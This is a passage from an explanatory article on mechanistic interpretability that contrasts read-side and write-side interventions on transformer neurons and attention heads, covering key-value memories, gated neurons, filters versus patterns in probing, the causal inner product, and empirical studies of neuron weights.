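# Read-side and write-side interventions on transformer components

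## What a component reads and what it writes

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most current large language models, takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). It turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers to predict the next token. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study what the parts of such a network compute, often describe a part by the pattern it responds to in the model's internal state and the vector it adds to that state in response. Someone who wants to alter the part, perhaps because it contributes to toxic output, can change either one. A read-side intervention changes what the part responds to, and a write-side intervention changes what it adds. The two can have quite different results, even on a single neuron.

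### The residual stream

This way of describing transformers owes most to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic. They treated the vector at each token position as a running total. It starts as the token's embedding (the vector the model stores for that token), and every layer adds its output to it. This running total is the residual stream. A layer has two blocks: an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron", also called a feed-forward block), which works on each position separately. If x is the stream at one position, a layer does this:

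x_mid = x + Attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

The shorthand leaves out the attention block's access to earlier positions. After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by an output matrix, the unembedding, to get one score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Since the final stream is a sum, each logit is a sum too. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the full sum, with a separate term for every attention head and every MLP block.

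A block reads from the residual stream by multiplying it by a weight matrix, which amounts to taking dot products between the stream and a set of fixed vectors. A dot product is large when two vectors point the same way and zero when they are at right angles, so a block cannot detect anything at right angles to all of its reading vectors. A block writes by adding a vector to the stream. As Elhage and colleagues point out, that vector stays there until a later component adds its negative, so many later components can read it, and a layer near the end can read what the second layer wrote.

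Two things complicate this account. First, modern models rescale the stream before each block reads it. Researchers usually fold the fixed part of that step into the weights and treat the rest as a scale factor. This works for most purposes, but because of the rescaling, adding a very large vector to the stream makes everything else in it smaller when later blocks read it. Second, some newer designs have more than one stream. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026) examines a model with four parallel streams (mHC stands for manifold-constrained hyper-connections) and separate learned maps for reading and writing. At 38.4 percent of its 86 attention and MLP sites, the site reads mainly from one stream and writes mainly to another. Nearly all the work on reading and writing concerns the standard design with one stream.

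### Neurons in an MLP layer

An MLP layer consists of two matrices with a simple nonlinear function f between them. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, rewrote it as a sum over neurons. Leaving out constant terms:

MLP(x) = Σ a_i(x) v_i, where a_i(x) = f(k_i · x)

Each i refers to one neuron. Its key vector k_i comes from the first matrix, and its value vector v_i comes from the second. The number a_i(x) is the neuron's activation, which Geva and colleagues call the memory coefficient. A common choice of f is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. With ReLU, if the stream's match with k_i is positive, the neuron adds v_i multiplied by the strength of that match. If the match is negative, it adds nothing.

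Geva and colleagues give the example of a neuron whose key vector responds to text that describes a period of time and ends in "a", and whose value vector favours "while" as the next word. Nothing in the formula ties the two vectors together, so replacing the value vector with one that favours "banana" would not change where the neuron fires. In the 16-layer model they studied, a typical text gave between 10 and 50 percent of a layer's 4,096 neurons a positive activation, so the layer adds a blend of hundreds of value vectors.

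The terms come from the idea that the layer acts as a memory with entries looked up by key, which the same authors later tested against the texts that activate neurons. "Key" also has other meanings. Attention heads have key vectors, and some papers on weight editing use "key" for the whole list of activations entering the second matrix.

The key and value vectors have the same length as the stream, so they can be compared directly. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) classifies neurons by this comparison. A neuron may strengthen the direction it detects by writing that same direction, weaken it by writing the opposite, or write something unrelated. Some neurons fall in between, such as one that detects Ireland and writes Dublin.

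### Gated neurons

Most recent models use a variant in which each neuron takes two readings and multiplies them. Shazeer introduced several versions in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), and the one called SwiGLU spread to major model families including PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen, as *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) recounts. A SwiGLU neuron has a gate vector, an input vector and an output vector:

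a(x) = Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x)

and it adds a(x) w_out to the stream. Swish is a smoothed relative of ReLU. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, describe the division of labour: the gate vector controls whether the neuron fires, and the input vector sets the sign of its activation.

A ReLU neuron can only add its value vector, but a gated neuron can also subtract its output vector, and does so whenever the gate is open and the stream points against w_in. Gerstner and Schütze note that Swish is slightly negative for weakly negative inputs, so an almost-closed gate reverses the sign of whatever gets through. They also note that flipping the signs of both w_in and w_out leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged. You therefore can't tell from the output vector alone whether a neuron promotes or suppresses a concept.

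Groups of neurons also have a read side and a write side. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) works with features spread over several neurons and computes two directions for each feature. The direction the MLP reads is a weighted sum of the neurons' input weights, and the direction it writes is a weighted sum of their output weights.

### Attention heads

An attention block contains several heads working in parallel, each of which adds its own output to the stream. A head copies information from some token positions to others, using four matrices. The query matrix W_Q acts on the stream at the current position i, and the key matrix W_K acts on the stream at every position j up to and including i. Their dot products, after a step that turns them into positive numbers adding up to one (the softmax), become the attention weights A_ij. The value matrix W_V then extracts something from each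 position, and the output matrix W_O converts it into a vector for the stream:

A_ij = softmax over j of (x_i W_Q) · (x_j W_K) / √d

head output at i = Σ A_ij x_j W_V W_O

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. The queries and keys determine where the head looks. The value and output matrices determine what it carries. Elhage and colleagues stress that these are separable: change W_Q or W_K and the head looks somewhere else but processes what it finds there by the old rule, change W_O and it looks in the same places but delivers something different.

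The parallel with neurons is loose in two respects. A neuron always writes a multiple of one fixed vector, whereas what a head writes also depends on the content of the positions it attends to. W_V also reads from the stream, as W_Q and W_K do. Authors therefore classify the matrices differently. Ferrando and colleagues count the query-key pair as reading and the value-output pair as writing. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning*, use three groups: direct reads (queries and keys), internal reads (the value matrix and the MLP's input and gate matrices), and writes (the output matrices of heads and MLPs). Internal reads take in the stream but affect it only through a further output matrix. This three-way split seems more accurate. In a two-way split, the query and key matrices are a head's read weights and the output matrix holds its write weights, but W_V doesn't fit cleanly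 into either group.

In many models, several heads share one key matrix and one value matrix, so editing these matrices for one head also changes the other heads that share them. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, therefore transplanted only the query and output matrices when they moved single heads from one model to another.

### Tools for inspecting and intervening

Vocabulary projection multiplies an internal vector by the model's output matrix to show which tokens the vector would promote. For example, a value vector might promote "press", "news" and "media". The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) cautions that this method assumes the vector uses the same coordinates as the final layer, an assumption that is less safe inside blocks and in models whose representations rotate from layer to layer.

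A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained to tell from the residual stream whether a concept is present. Its weights give a direction, much like a key vector. High accuracy shows that the information can be decoded from the stream, but not that any component of the model reads along that direction.

Steering adds a vector s to the residual stream while the model runs, replacing x with x + αs, where α sets the strength. A common way to compute s is to average the stream over prompts that bring out a behaviour and subtract its average over prompts that bring out the opposite.

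Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero or to an average. Zeroing can push the model into states that never occur in normal use, which makes the result harder to interpret. Activation patching replaces an internal value with the one from another run or another model. In an example from Ferrando and colleagues, patching an MLP output from a run on "Paris is in" into a run on "Rome is in" changes the prediction from Italy to France. Path patching replaces only what one component sends to one chosen later component, without changing what it sends to other components.

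Researchers train sparse autoencoders to reconstruct a model's internal vectors from a few active units at a time. The full dictionary typically has 16 to 128 times as many units as the stream has dimensions. Each unit, or feature, has an encoder direction that detects a pattern and a decoder direction that represents it in the stream. This closely resembles the neuron formula, with the encoder direction as the key and the decoder direction as the value. But the autoencoder is separate from the model, so its features describe the stream rather than help produce it.

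### Sorting interventions by side

A read-side intervention changes a component's read weights or the input that only it receives. A write-side intervention changes the vector that the component adds to the stream when it is active. For a simple neuron that contributes a(x) v, the common operations are as follows.

| Operation | Contribution afterwards | Side |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the key vector (or a gated neuron's gate or input vector) | a′(x) v | Read |
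| Remove a direction from this neuron's input only | a′(x) v | Read |
| Edit the value vector | a(x) v′ | Write |
| Multiply the activation by c | c a(x) v | Neither alone |
| Ablate | zero, or an average | Neither alone |
| Patch the activation from a run on x′ | a(x′) v | Neither alone |
| Add a vector s to the stream | a(x + s) v, and likewise for every later reader | Write, in form |

Removing a direction from a neuron's input counts as read-side because it is equivalent to editing the neuron's key. If u is a unit vector, removing its component from the stream x gives a dot product with the key k of (x − (x · u)u) · k. This equals x · (k − (k · u)u), which is the original stream read with an edited key.

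Avrahamy and colleagues made this kind of cut on both sides of real neurons, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-it. They split a neuron's weight vectors into directions that each go with a small set of related tokens, then removed one direction at a time. When they took one out of the gate vector, the neuron's activation fell towards zero on texts that matched it and barely moved on the neuron's other texts. When they took one out of the output vector, the related tokens became 87 to 90 percent rarer in what the model produced when asked to decode that vector, while removing some other direction made them slightly more common on average. So the pieces on the input side respond to different texts, and the pieces on the output side all go into the stream together every time the neuron fires. (The output test decodes the weight vector in isolation, so it is weaker evidence about what the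 model would write in ordinary use.)

The activation is harder to place. It depends on the read weights and has an effect only through the write weights, and some changes to it are indistinguishable from changes to either. For a ReLU neuron and any c that isn't negative,

f(ck · x) v = c f(k · x) v = f(k · x) (cv)

so scaling the key, scaling the activation and scaling the value vector are one and the same intervention. Setting c to zero gives ablation. An experiment that only switches a neuron off thus cannot reveal whether its detecting or its writing was the thing that mattered. For gated neurons the equation still holds if one scales w_in, but not exactly if one scales w_gate, because Swish of a doubled input isn't double the Swish. Holding the activation at a fixed number is different again. The neuron then writes the same amount of v whatever the text, and no rescaling of v could achieve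 that.

Steering resembles adding a component that always writes s. All later components receive the altered stream, so steering isn't a read-side intervention on any particular one, but its effect on the output of later blocks depends on their read weights. In path patching, a changed output is a write-side change to the sender if it goes to every receiver, and a read-side change to the receiver if it goes to only one.

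How long a change lasts doesn't depend on whether it is on the read side or the write side. Edits to weights persist, while changes to activations or to the stream last only until the run ends. Sun and colleagues argue that weight edits and activation changes can also answer different questions, since a component can look important in activation patching merely because it gathers and passes on signals from earlier components, even when its own weights do little to implement the behaviour.

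## Why changing the two sides has different effects

### One neuron

A simple neuron adds a(x) v to the residual stream, where a(x) = f(k · x). Adding a vector d to its value vector changes that contribution by

a(x) d

and replacing its key vector k with k′ changes it by

(a′(x) − a(x)) v

The value edit does nothing on texts where the neuron is silent. Where the neuron fires, the change points along d, and d can be any vector at all. The key edit can act on any text, including texts the neuron never responded to before, but it can only add or take away amounts of v. (Editing both at once produces an extra term, (a′(x) − a(x)) d, so the effect of a joint edit isn't the sum of the two separate effects.)

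Suppose a ReLU neuron without a bias term has key vector k = (1, 0, 0) and value vector v = (0, 2, 1) in a stream with three coordinates. The second coordinate makes insults more likely, and the third makes informal wording more likely. Someone who wants fewer insults first changes the key vector, then restores it and changes the value vector instead.

| Input | Original output | Key changed to (0, 0, 1/3) | Value changed to (0, 0, 1) |
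|---|---|---|---|
| A = (2, 0, 0) | (0, 4, 2) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 2) |
| B = (1, 0, 3) | (0, 2, 1) | (0, 2, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |
| C = (0, 0, 3) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 2, 1) | (0, 0, 0) |

The key edit stops the neuron from activating on A, which removes both the insult and the informal wording. The insult remains in full on B, and the neuron now promotes an insult on C, where it previously had no effect. The value edit removes the insult everywhere and keeps the informal wording, but it can't treat A and B differently. If B were dialogue in which the insult belonged, the value edit would remove it there too.

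The new firing on C would occur with any key that silences A and keeps B at 1. B is the sum of C and half of A, so a key's match with B is its match with C plus half its match with A. If the key silences A, its match with C must therefore be at least 1. With a bias term, the neuron can fire on B alone, for example with the key (1, 0, 2/3) and a bias of −2. In general, though, a key edit moves a flat boundary through the space of inputs, and texts that lie near each other in that space tend to cross it together.

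Ablation gives zero in all three rows, so it reveals none of this. It can also understate how much editing a neuron can change the model's output. Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, describe a model that had memorised the opening sentence of *Pride and Prejudice*. Zeroing one neuron left the memorised continuation in place, but rewriting that neuron's output vector, with its activation unchanged, produced a different continuation. Ablation can only remove the neuron's contribution, a(x) v, whereas editing the vector can replace it with a contribution that lowers the unwanted token's logit.

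A gated neuron's activation a(x) can be negative, and when it is, a(x) d points the opposite way from d. Hakimi and colleagues choose the sign of their edit from the sign of the activation at one position in the memorised text. On another text where the activation has the opposite sign, the same edit would push towards the token it was meant to suppress. A key edit can also turn a gated neuron that adds v into one that subtracts it.

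All of this holds for a fixed input to the layer. In a running model, later layers read the altered stream, so their activations change too. Once the model produces a different token, the edited neuron's own input changes from the next position on.

### One writer with many readers, one reader with many writers

Now take a whole weight matrix W and a unit vector u that someone wants to remove. Ruscio and Thompson put the projection on whichever side of the matrix faces the residual stream. With vectors written as columns, that is the left side for a matrix that writes and the right side for one that reads:

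output edit: (I − uuᵀ) W

input edit: W (I − uuᵀ)

The value edit in the table was an output edit of this kind. Removing u = (0, 1, 0) from v = (0, 2, 1) leaves (0, 0, 1). Removing u from the neuron's key k changes nothing, because k has no component along u.

A model with 32 layers has 64 attention and MLP blocks. The tenth block reads the sum of the token embedding and the outputs of the nine earlier blocks. The 54 later blocks and the unembedding all read the tenth block's output. Removing u from that output removes the tenth block's contribution of u from what these 55 components read, but they still receive u from every other block that writes it. Removing u from the tenth block's input makes only that block insensitive to u, regardless of which source the u came from, while every other block responds to u as before.

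An output edit has little effect if several components write the same direction, while an input edit has little effect if several components read it. Editing the tenth block's input also changes what the block sends to all 55 receivers, though only along directions it could already write.

Read-side and write-side edits have the same effect on behaviour when made everywhere. Let P = I − uuᵀ. One copy of the model applies P to the output of everything that writes to the stream, including the embedding and any bias terms. A second copy applies P to the input of everything that reads from the stream, including the unembedding. Let y be the stream in the first copy and x the stream in the second. At the start, y = Px. If this holds before a block, the block receives the same vector in both copies and computes the same output F. The first copy then adds PF to its stream and the second adds F.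 Since Px + PF = P(x + F), the relation still holds after the block. At the end, the unembedding receives the same vector in both copies, so they predict the same tokens.

A probe can still tell the two copies apart, because anyone monitoring the model can read u in the second copy's stream but not in the first's. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes the concepts a model expresses from those it relies on. For example, a model that screens résumés may represent an applicant's gender as long as its decision doesn't depend on it. Editing every reader stops the model from relying on a concept but keeps the representation, while editing every writer removes both.

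Normalisation, which rescales the stream before each block reads it, breaks the exact match between removing u from every write and removing it from every read, because the scale depends on the stream's length. The length excludes u if no component writes it, but still includes u if the readers remove it after normalisation. The rest of the stream is therefore larger with write-side removal, by a factor of 1/√(1 − c²), where c is the cosine between the original stream and u. When u makes up a tenth of the stream's squared length, the factor is 1.05, which hardly matters. When it makes up half, the factor is 1.41. For the same reason, removing a large contribution along u from a single component's output can enlarge everything else that later blocks read.

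Normalisation usually multiplies each coordinate of the stream by a learned gain before the weight matrix W acts. Replacing W with W(I − uuᵀ) then makes the block insensitive to the wrong direction, which is u divided coordinate by coordinate by the gains. To make it insensitive to u itself, one has to fold the gains into W before applying the projection. Models that also subtract the stream's mean need a further correction unless the entries of u sum to zero.

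### Filters and patterns

So far we have assumed that u is known. In practice, researchers estimate it from examples with and without a concept. The two standard methods, using a probe's weights or taking the difference between the two groups' averages, give different estimates.

A useful explanation of why changing the two sides has different effects comes from brain imaging. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) distinguish a filter, the weights used to extract a signal from several measurement channels, from a pattern, which describes how strongly the signal appears in each channel. Suppose channel 1 records the signal of interest plus a heartbeat, and channel 2 records only the heartbeat. Subtracting channel 2 from channel 1 gives the best readout, so the filter is (1, −1). The pattern is (1, 0)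 because the signal is absent from channel 2. A surgeon who used the filter to locate the source of the signal could therefore operate in the wrong place.

The general formula takes two lines. Let m be the difference between the mean stream with the concept and the mean without it, and let S be the covariance matrix of the stream within each group, which records how the coordinates vary together for reasons unrelated to the concept. A probe w gives each example the score w · x. It separates the groups well if the gap between their average scores is large compared with the spread inside each group, which means making

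(w · m)² / (wᵀ S w)

as large as possible. Setting the derivative to zero gives Sw ∝ m, and hence

w ∝ S⁻¹ m

This is the linear discriminant. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) point out in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* that no other score separates the two groups better if both follow normal distributions with the same covariance.

If m = (1, 0) and S = [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]], the concept moves only the first coordinate, while unrelated variation moves both coordinates together. The discriminant is proportional to (1, −0.9), which is 42 degrees away from m. The second coordinate alone contains no information about the concept, but it gets a large negative weight because the probe can use it to estimate and subtract the unrelated variation in the first. With normal distributions, a random example with the concept scores higher than a random example without it 95 percent of the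 time on the discriminant and 76 percent of the time on m.

Changing the correlation from 0.9 to −0.9 turns the discriminant by 84 degrees, to (1, 0.9), although the concept has not moved. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) makes the general point that when a linear model's input contains a distractor (structured variation unrelated to the signal), the distractor largely determines the direction of the weight vector. In an example constructed by Haufe and colleagues, the best classifier gives twice as much weight to a channel with no information about the classes as to the channel with all of it.

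Haufe and colleagues prove that, for a single signal, multiplying the filter by the covariance matrix of the whole dataset gives a vector proportional to the pattern. For the discriminant, this vector points exactly along m. The filter and pattern share a direction only when m is an axis of the unrelated variation (an eigenvector of S), for instance when that variation is equally large in every direction.

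In the example, projecting the discriminant direction out of the stream leaves the group means (0.45, 0.50) apart, and a new probe on what remains still ranks a random pair correctly 63 percent of the time. Projecting out m brings the means together, and no linear probe then does better than chance. The direction to remove is therefore the pattern m, on both the input and output sides. A neuron with key k stops responding to the average shift between the groups when k · m = 0, and making k perpendicular to the discriminant doesn't achieve this. Even removing m may not erase the concept entirely. In image classifiers, Fel and colleagues found that projecting a concept out can leave information in the covariance that a quadratic probe can recover but a linear one can't.

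A gentler edit uses both directions. With w scaled so that w · m = 1, it replaces x with x − (w · x) m. The filter w measures how much of the concept is present, and the edit subtracts that amount of the pattern m. In the example this turns (x₁, x₂) into (0.9x₂, x₂), so the first coordinate keeps only the part that the second one predicts, whereas plain removal of m would set it to zero. The gentler edit is in effect a linear neuron with key w and value −m, and that seems the most natural way to think about the two sides of any component. The key is a filter, which may need to point well away from a concept to detect it, and the value is a displacement. A neuron that detected the concept in this example as well as possible and wrote the same concept back would have a key and a value 42 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.74. A gap that large between a trained neuron's key and value therefore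 doesn't show that it detects one concept and writes another.

In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) compared filters and patterns in trained networks, using concepts whose true direction they could measure. They added artificial concepts to image datasets, such as a timestamp on 1 percent of the melanoma photographs in a collection of skin images, and found the true direction by running the network on each image with and without the concept. In all 13 convolutional layers of one architecture, on three datasets, patterns were closer to the true direction, while filters better separated images with the concept from those without it. Sadeghi and Becker report that in each of three language models, the direction that best detected truthfulness or sentiment was not the one that best steered it.

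### The causal inner product

Some of the trouble comes from treating detecting directions (probes) and writing directions (displacements) as the same kind of object. If the units of the stream's first coordinate change so that all its values double, a displacement along that coordinate doubles too, but a probe's weight on it must halve to keep the scores the same. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) generalizes this to any invertible change of coordinates A, under which a displacement v becomes Av and a probe w becomes A⁻ᵀw (the inverse transpose of A, applied to w). Their product w · v stays the same, but the angle between them generally doesn't. The paper proves that no rule for turning probes into displacements works in all coordinate systems, except the rule that turns every probe into zero. Any other rule requires choosing an inner product,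 which determines which directions count as perpendicular.

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, analyze the end of the model, where the probability of a token y after a context x is proportional to exp(λ(x) · γ(y)). λ(x) is the final stream vector, and γ(y) is the token's row in the unembedding matrix. They treat a concept such as male versus female as a set of word pairs that differ only in that concept, like "king" and "queen". If the differences γ("queen") − γ("king"), γ("woman") − γ("man") and so on all point in the same direction g, then λ(x) · g measures the concept, because the log-odds of "queen" against "king" are proportional to it.

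Changing a concept requires a different vector from the one that measures it. To change only gender, adding a vector h to λ should make "queen" more likely relative to "king" without making French more likely relative to English. So h must have a positive dot product with the measuring direction for gender and a zero dot product with the measuring direction of every concept that can vary independently of gender. Suppose gender has the measuring direction (1, 0) and language has (0.6, 0.8). Adding (1, 0) would raise the log-odds of French over English as well as those of "queen" over "king". The vector that changes gender alone is proportional to (0.8, −0.6), which is about 37 degrees from (1, 0).

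Park and colleagues define a causal inner product as one under which the measuring directions of any two independently variable concepts are perpendicular. They prove that it converts each measuring direction into the matching steering direction, provided that there are enough independent concepts to span the space. To compute it they use

h = Cov(γ)⁻¹ g

where Cov(γ) is the covariance of the unembedding vectors over the whole vocabulary, with every token counted equally. The formula resembles the discriminant, but the roles are reversed. There an inverse covariance of hidden states turned the direction of change into the best detector. Here an inverse covariance of token vectors turns a measuring direction into a direction of change.

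The derivation assumes that a causal inner product exists. It also assumes that, for a token drawn at random from the vocabulary, the values of independent concepts are uncorrelated, so knowing that a word is French doesn't help predict whether it refers to a woman. Even with these assumptions, the theory leaves one free number for each dimension of the space, and Park and colleagues set them all to 1 without a principle for doing so. Their derivation covers only the last layer, and they say explicitly that they don't address intermediate layers or the model's weights, where most read-side and write-side edits take place.

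Their tests used the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 and 27 concepts. Most pairs of concept vectors were nearly perpendicular, and adding the gender vector after "Long live the" made "queen" more likely than "king" with almost no effect on capitalisation. These results are weaker support than they look. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular anyway, and that rescaling by an inverse covariance can make concept vectors nearly perpendicular even when the concepts aren't independent. A blog post, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, reports the same pattern where the theory doesn't predict it. The same objection applies to the steering test. At the last layer, the change in the log-odds of "King" against "king" is the causal inner product between the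 gender direction and γ("King") − γ("king"), so a near-zero effect on capitalisation isn't evidence separate from the perpendicularity result.

Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) drop the single fixed inner product in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*. They call adding a probe vector directly to λ a "type mismatch". Their method, dual steering, instead adds it to the average of the token unembedding vectors, weighted by the model's current predicted probabilities, and then finds the λ that corresponds to the new average. For a small step, this again multiplies the probe by an inverse covariance of token vectors, but the covariance now weights each token by its predicted probability. If all tokens were equally likely, the result would be the 2023 formula. Of the vectors that reach a given probe score, dual steering gives the one whose predictions diverge least from the original. The proof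 that it also preserves other concepts assumes that the probe is accurate everywhere and that predictions split cleanly into the target concept and everything else. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards third-person verbs by ordinary addition put probability on unrelated tokens such as "to" along the way, while dual steering moved it directly from "maintain" to "maintains".

Neither version provides an inner product for a transformer's middle layers. Researchers who compare a neuron's key with its value in those layers, or reuse a probe as a steering vector, nearly always use the ordinary dot product. Normalisation partly justifies that choice, because the model uses Euclidean length to rescale the residual stream, and stretching the coordinates would change that length. But this doesn't imply that concepts that vary independently have orthogonal directions.

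## What weights and trigger texts show about keys and values

The formula for a neuron allows its key and value to be unrelated, so researchers have to study trained models to find out whether they are. They have learned a good deal without changing the models, by reading the texts that activate a neuron most and examining its weights.

### What activates a key

In 2020, Geva and colleagues collected trigger texts for neurons in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. They picked ten neurons at random from each layer, 160 out of 65,536, and computed each one's activation on every prefix of every sentence in the training data. (The sentence "I love dogs" has three prefixes: "I", "I love" and "I love dogs".) For each neuron, a graduate student read the 25 prefixes with the highest activations and wrote down every pattern that at least three of the prefixes shared. The student also marked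 each pattern as shallow, such as a repeated final word, or semantic, such as a common topic.

The annotators found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. Between 65 and 80 percent of the prefixes fitted some pattern. In layers 1 to 9 the patterns were mostly shallow. For example, one key in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes". Semantic patterns were more common in layers 10 to 16, where one key responded to text about television shows with no word in common. A mechanical test on 1,600 keys was consistent with this. Deleting the last token of a trigger text changed the activation more than deleting the first, but the effect of deleting the last token was smaller in the upper layers.

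It is harder to say how much a shared pattern proves, because the texts that best match almost any direction in the stream will have something in common, and the 2020 study didn't test random directions. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) had a language model describe a neuron from its trigger texts, then use the description to predict where the neuron would be active in new text. Neurons from a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B scored 0.71 out of 1, compared with 0.68 for neurons with random weights.

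### What a value promotes

Geva and colleagues then tested whether a neuron's value matches its key. They applied vocabulary projection to each value vector and checked whether the top token was the one that followed the neuron's strongest trigger text. In layers 1 to 10 it almost never was. From layer 11 the match rate rose, reaching 3.5 percent. A random token from the vocabulary would match 0.0004 percent of the time, so keys and values in the upper layers are clearly related. Even in those layers, though, the great majority of neurons did not match.

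The test was strict because a value vector that promotes a whole class of words fails unless its top token comes next. The most sharply peaked value vectors did better. Of the 100 with the highest probability on a single token, 97 were in layers 11 to 16, and 46 had a top token that followed at least one of the neuron's 50 strongest triggers. One neuron's top token was "part", and that word came next after 92 percent of its top triggers, which were texts like "owing in large". The near-zero rate in the lower layers is hard to interpret, because what those neurons write may be used by later layers and not by the unembedding.

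In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) tested whether a value's top tokens belong together, without using trigger texts. Annotators looked at the top 30 tokens for each of 160 value vectors from the same Wikipedia model and 120 from GPT-2, and noted any concept that covered at least four of the 30. One GPT-2 vector favoured "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda". In the Wikipedia model, 55.1 percent of the top tokens fitted a concept, against 22.7 percent for random vectors of similar size. In GPT-2, the figures were 37 percent and 16 percent. Because this study had a random baseline, unlike the 2020 study, it is better evidence about values than the earlier study was about keys. The annotators also found concepts at every depth, which is consistent with the near-zero match rate in the lower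 layers because a value can promote drinks even when its trigger texts don't continue with one.

The 2022 paper also concluded that MLP layers work mainly by promoting tokens. When a token rose to first place in GPT-2, the strongest upward push from any of the layer's ten dominant neurons averaged 8.5 logits, and the strongest downward push averaged 4.9. When a token lost first place, the two were about equal, at 4.0 and 3.6, so it seems that other tokens overtook it more than the layer suppressed it. The last few layers were an exception, with strong pushes in both directions.

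Geva and colleagues fixed the activations of ten GPT-2 neurons with harmless-looking value vectors at 3, whatever the text. The share of toxic completions fell from 58.5 to 30.8 percent on prompts chosen to provoke them, though the model also became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. This result supports the interpretation of those ten values but isn't evidence about their keys, because fixing an activation bypasses the key.

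Later work has disputed the emphasis on promotion. Gerstner and Schütze write that Gurnee and colleagues (2024) found neurons in GPT-2 whose output vectors suppress a specific set of tokens, and that Voita and colleagues (2024) found neurons in another model that detect a token and then suppress it. In gated models, the distinction between promotion and suppression is less clear because the same neuron can add its output vector on one text and subtract it on another.

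### Whether a neuron is the right unit

An average of 3.6 patterns per key is an early sign of polysemanticity, the tendency of a neuron to respond to several unrelated things. If neurons are polysemantic, a key may not detect any single thing. Many researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders and to transcoders, which are similar but predict an MLP layer's output from its input.

Ye and colleagues checked whether the learned units are easier to interpret than neurons. On the description test, sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B scored 0.78 against 0.71 for neurons, but neurons scored 0.77 when only the ten most active at each token were counted. On a test of how well a few units can identify a concept, the scores were 0.85 and 0.83. Neurons did better at not splitting a simple concept across several units. One author rated 50 units of each kind without knowing which kind they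 were, and found no clear pattern in 36 of the neurons, 35 of the autoencoder features and 23 of the transcoder features. This is limited evidence, from one rater and a small sample, but it undercuts the idea that autoencoder features are interpretable and neurons aren't.

The learned units may also differ from the ones the model uses. Ye and colleagues compared value vectors with transcoder decoder directions. They found that 41 percent of neurons had no transcoder feature with a cosine above 0.3, and only 5.7 percent had one above 0.9. Shabalin and Piotrowski also looked for matches on the read side and found many more (*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, 2026). In the late layers of the largest Gemma 3 models, over half of transcoder activity came from features that closely matched one neuron in both what they read and what they wrote. At one late layer of Gemma 3 4B, the widest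 transcoders had a match for 93 percent of neurons. Much of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of layer and cutoff. Ye and colleagues studied a middle layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski found few matches in early layers, and they used cosine cutoffs of 0.6 or 0.7.

To make the comparison, Shabalin and Piotrowski needed a single reading direction for a gated neuron, which has two reading vectors. Write g for the gate reading and u for the input reading. When the gate is wide open, Swish(g) is close to g, so the activation is close to

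g u = ¼ [(u + g)² − (u − g)²]

A gated neuron has a strong positive activation only when the residual stream strongly matches w_in + w_gate, and a strong negative activation only when the stream strongly matches w_gate − w_in. The paper treats each gated neuron as two features that read from nearly perpendicular directions and write in opposite directions.

They also found that neurons were about as consistent as transcoder features at the top of their activation range, but noticeably less consistent across the whole range. Descriptions based on the 25 strongest texts, like those from 2020, therefore capture a neuron where it is most consistent, while an edit to its key also changes its response to other texts. Some concepts also have no neuron of their own. For specific two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature responded to the phrase in 76 percent of cases, and the best neuron in almost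 none.

The case for neurons has nevertheless become stronger. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B were enough to reproduce nearly all of the model's preference for verbs that agree with their subject, which is about as few units as autoencoder features required. Earlier comparisons made neurons look worse because they used the coordinates of the MLP's output, which combine the contributions of all the neurons. Using neuron activations instead made the sets of neurons about 100 times smaller. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) uses groups of neurons that support recurring behaviours as its unit of analysis. Neurons have a practical advantage for editing because their keys and values are weights of the model.

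### Angles between input and output weights

Weights alone can show how a neuron's read and write sides relate. Gerstner and Schütze computed the cosines between the input, gate and output vectors of every MLP neuron in 12 models from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. They used these cosines to sort the neurons into six classes, counting any value between −0.5 and 0.5 as zero. For cosines with the gate vector, only the absolute value matters, because flipping the signs of both the input and output vectors reverses those cosines without changing the neuron's output. The examples come from OLMo-7B.

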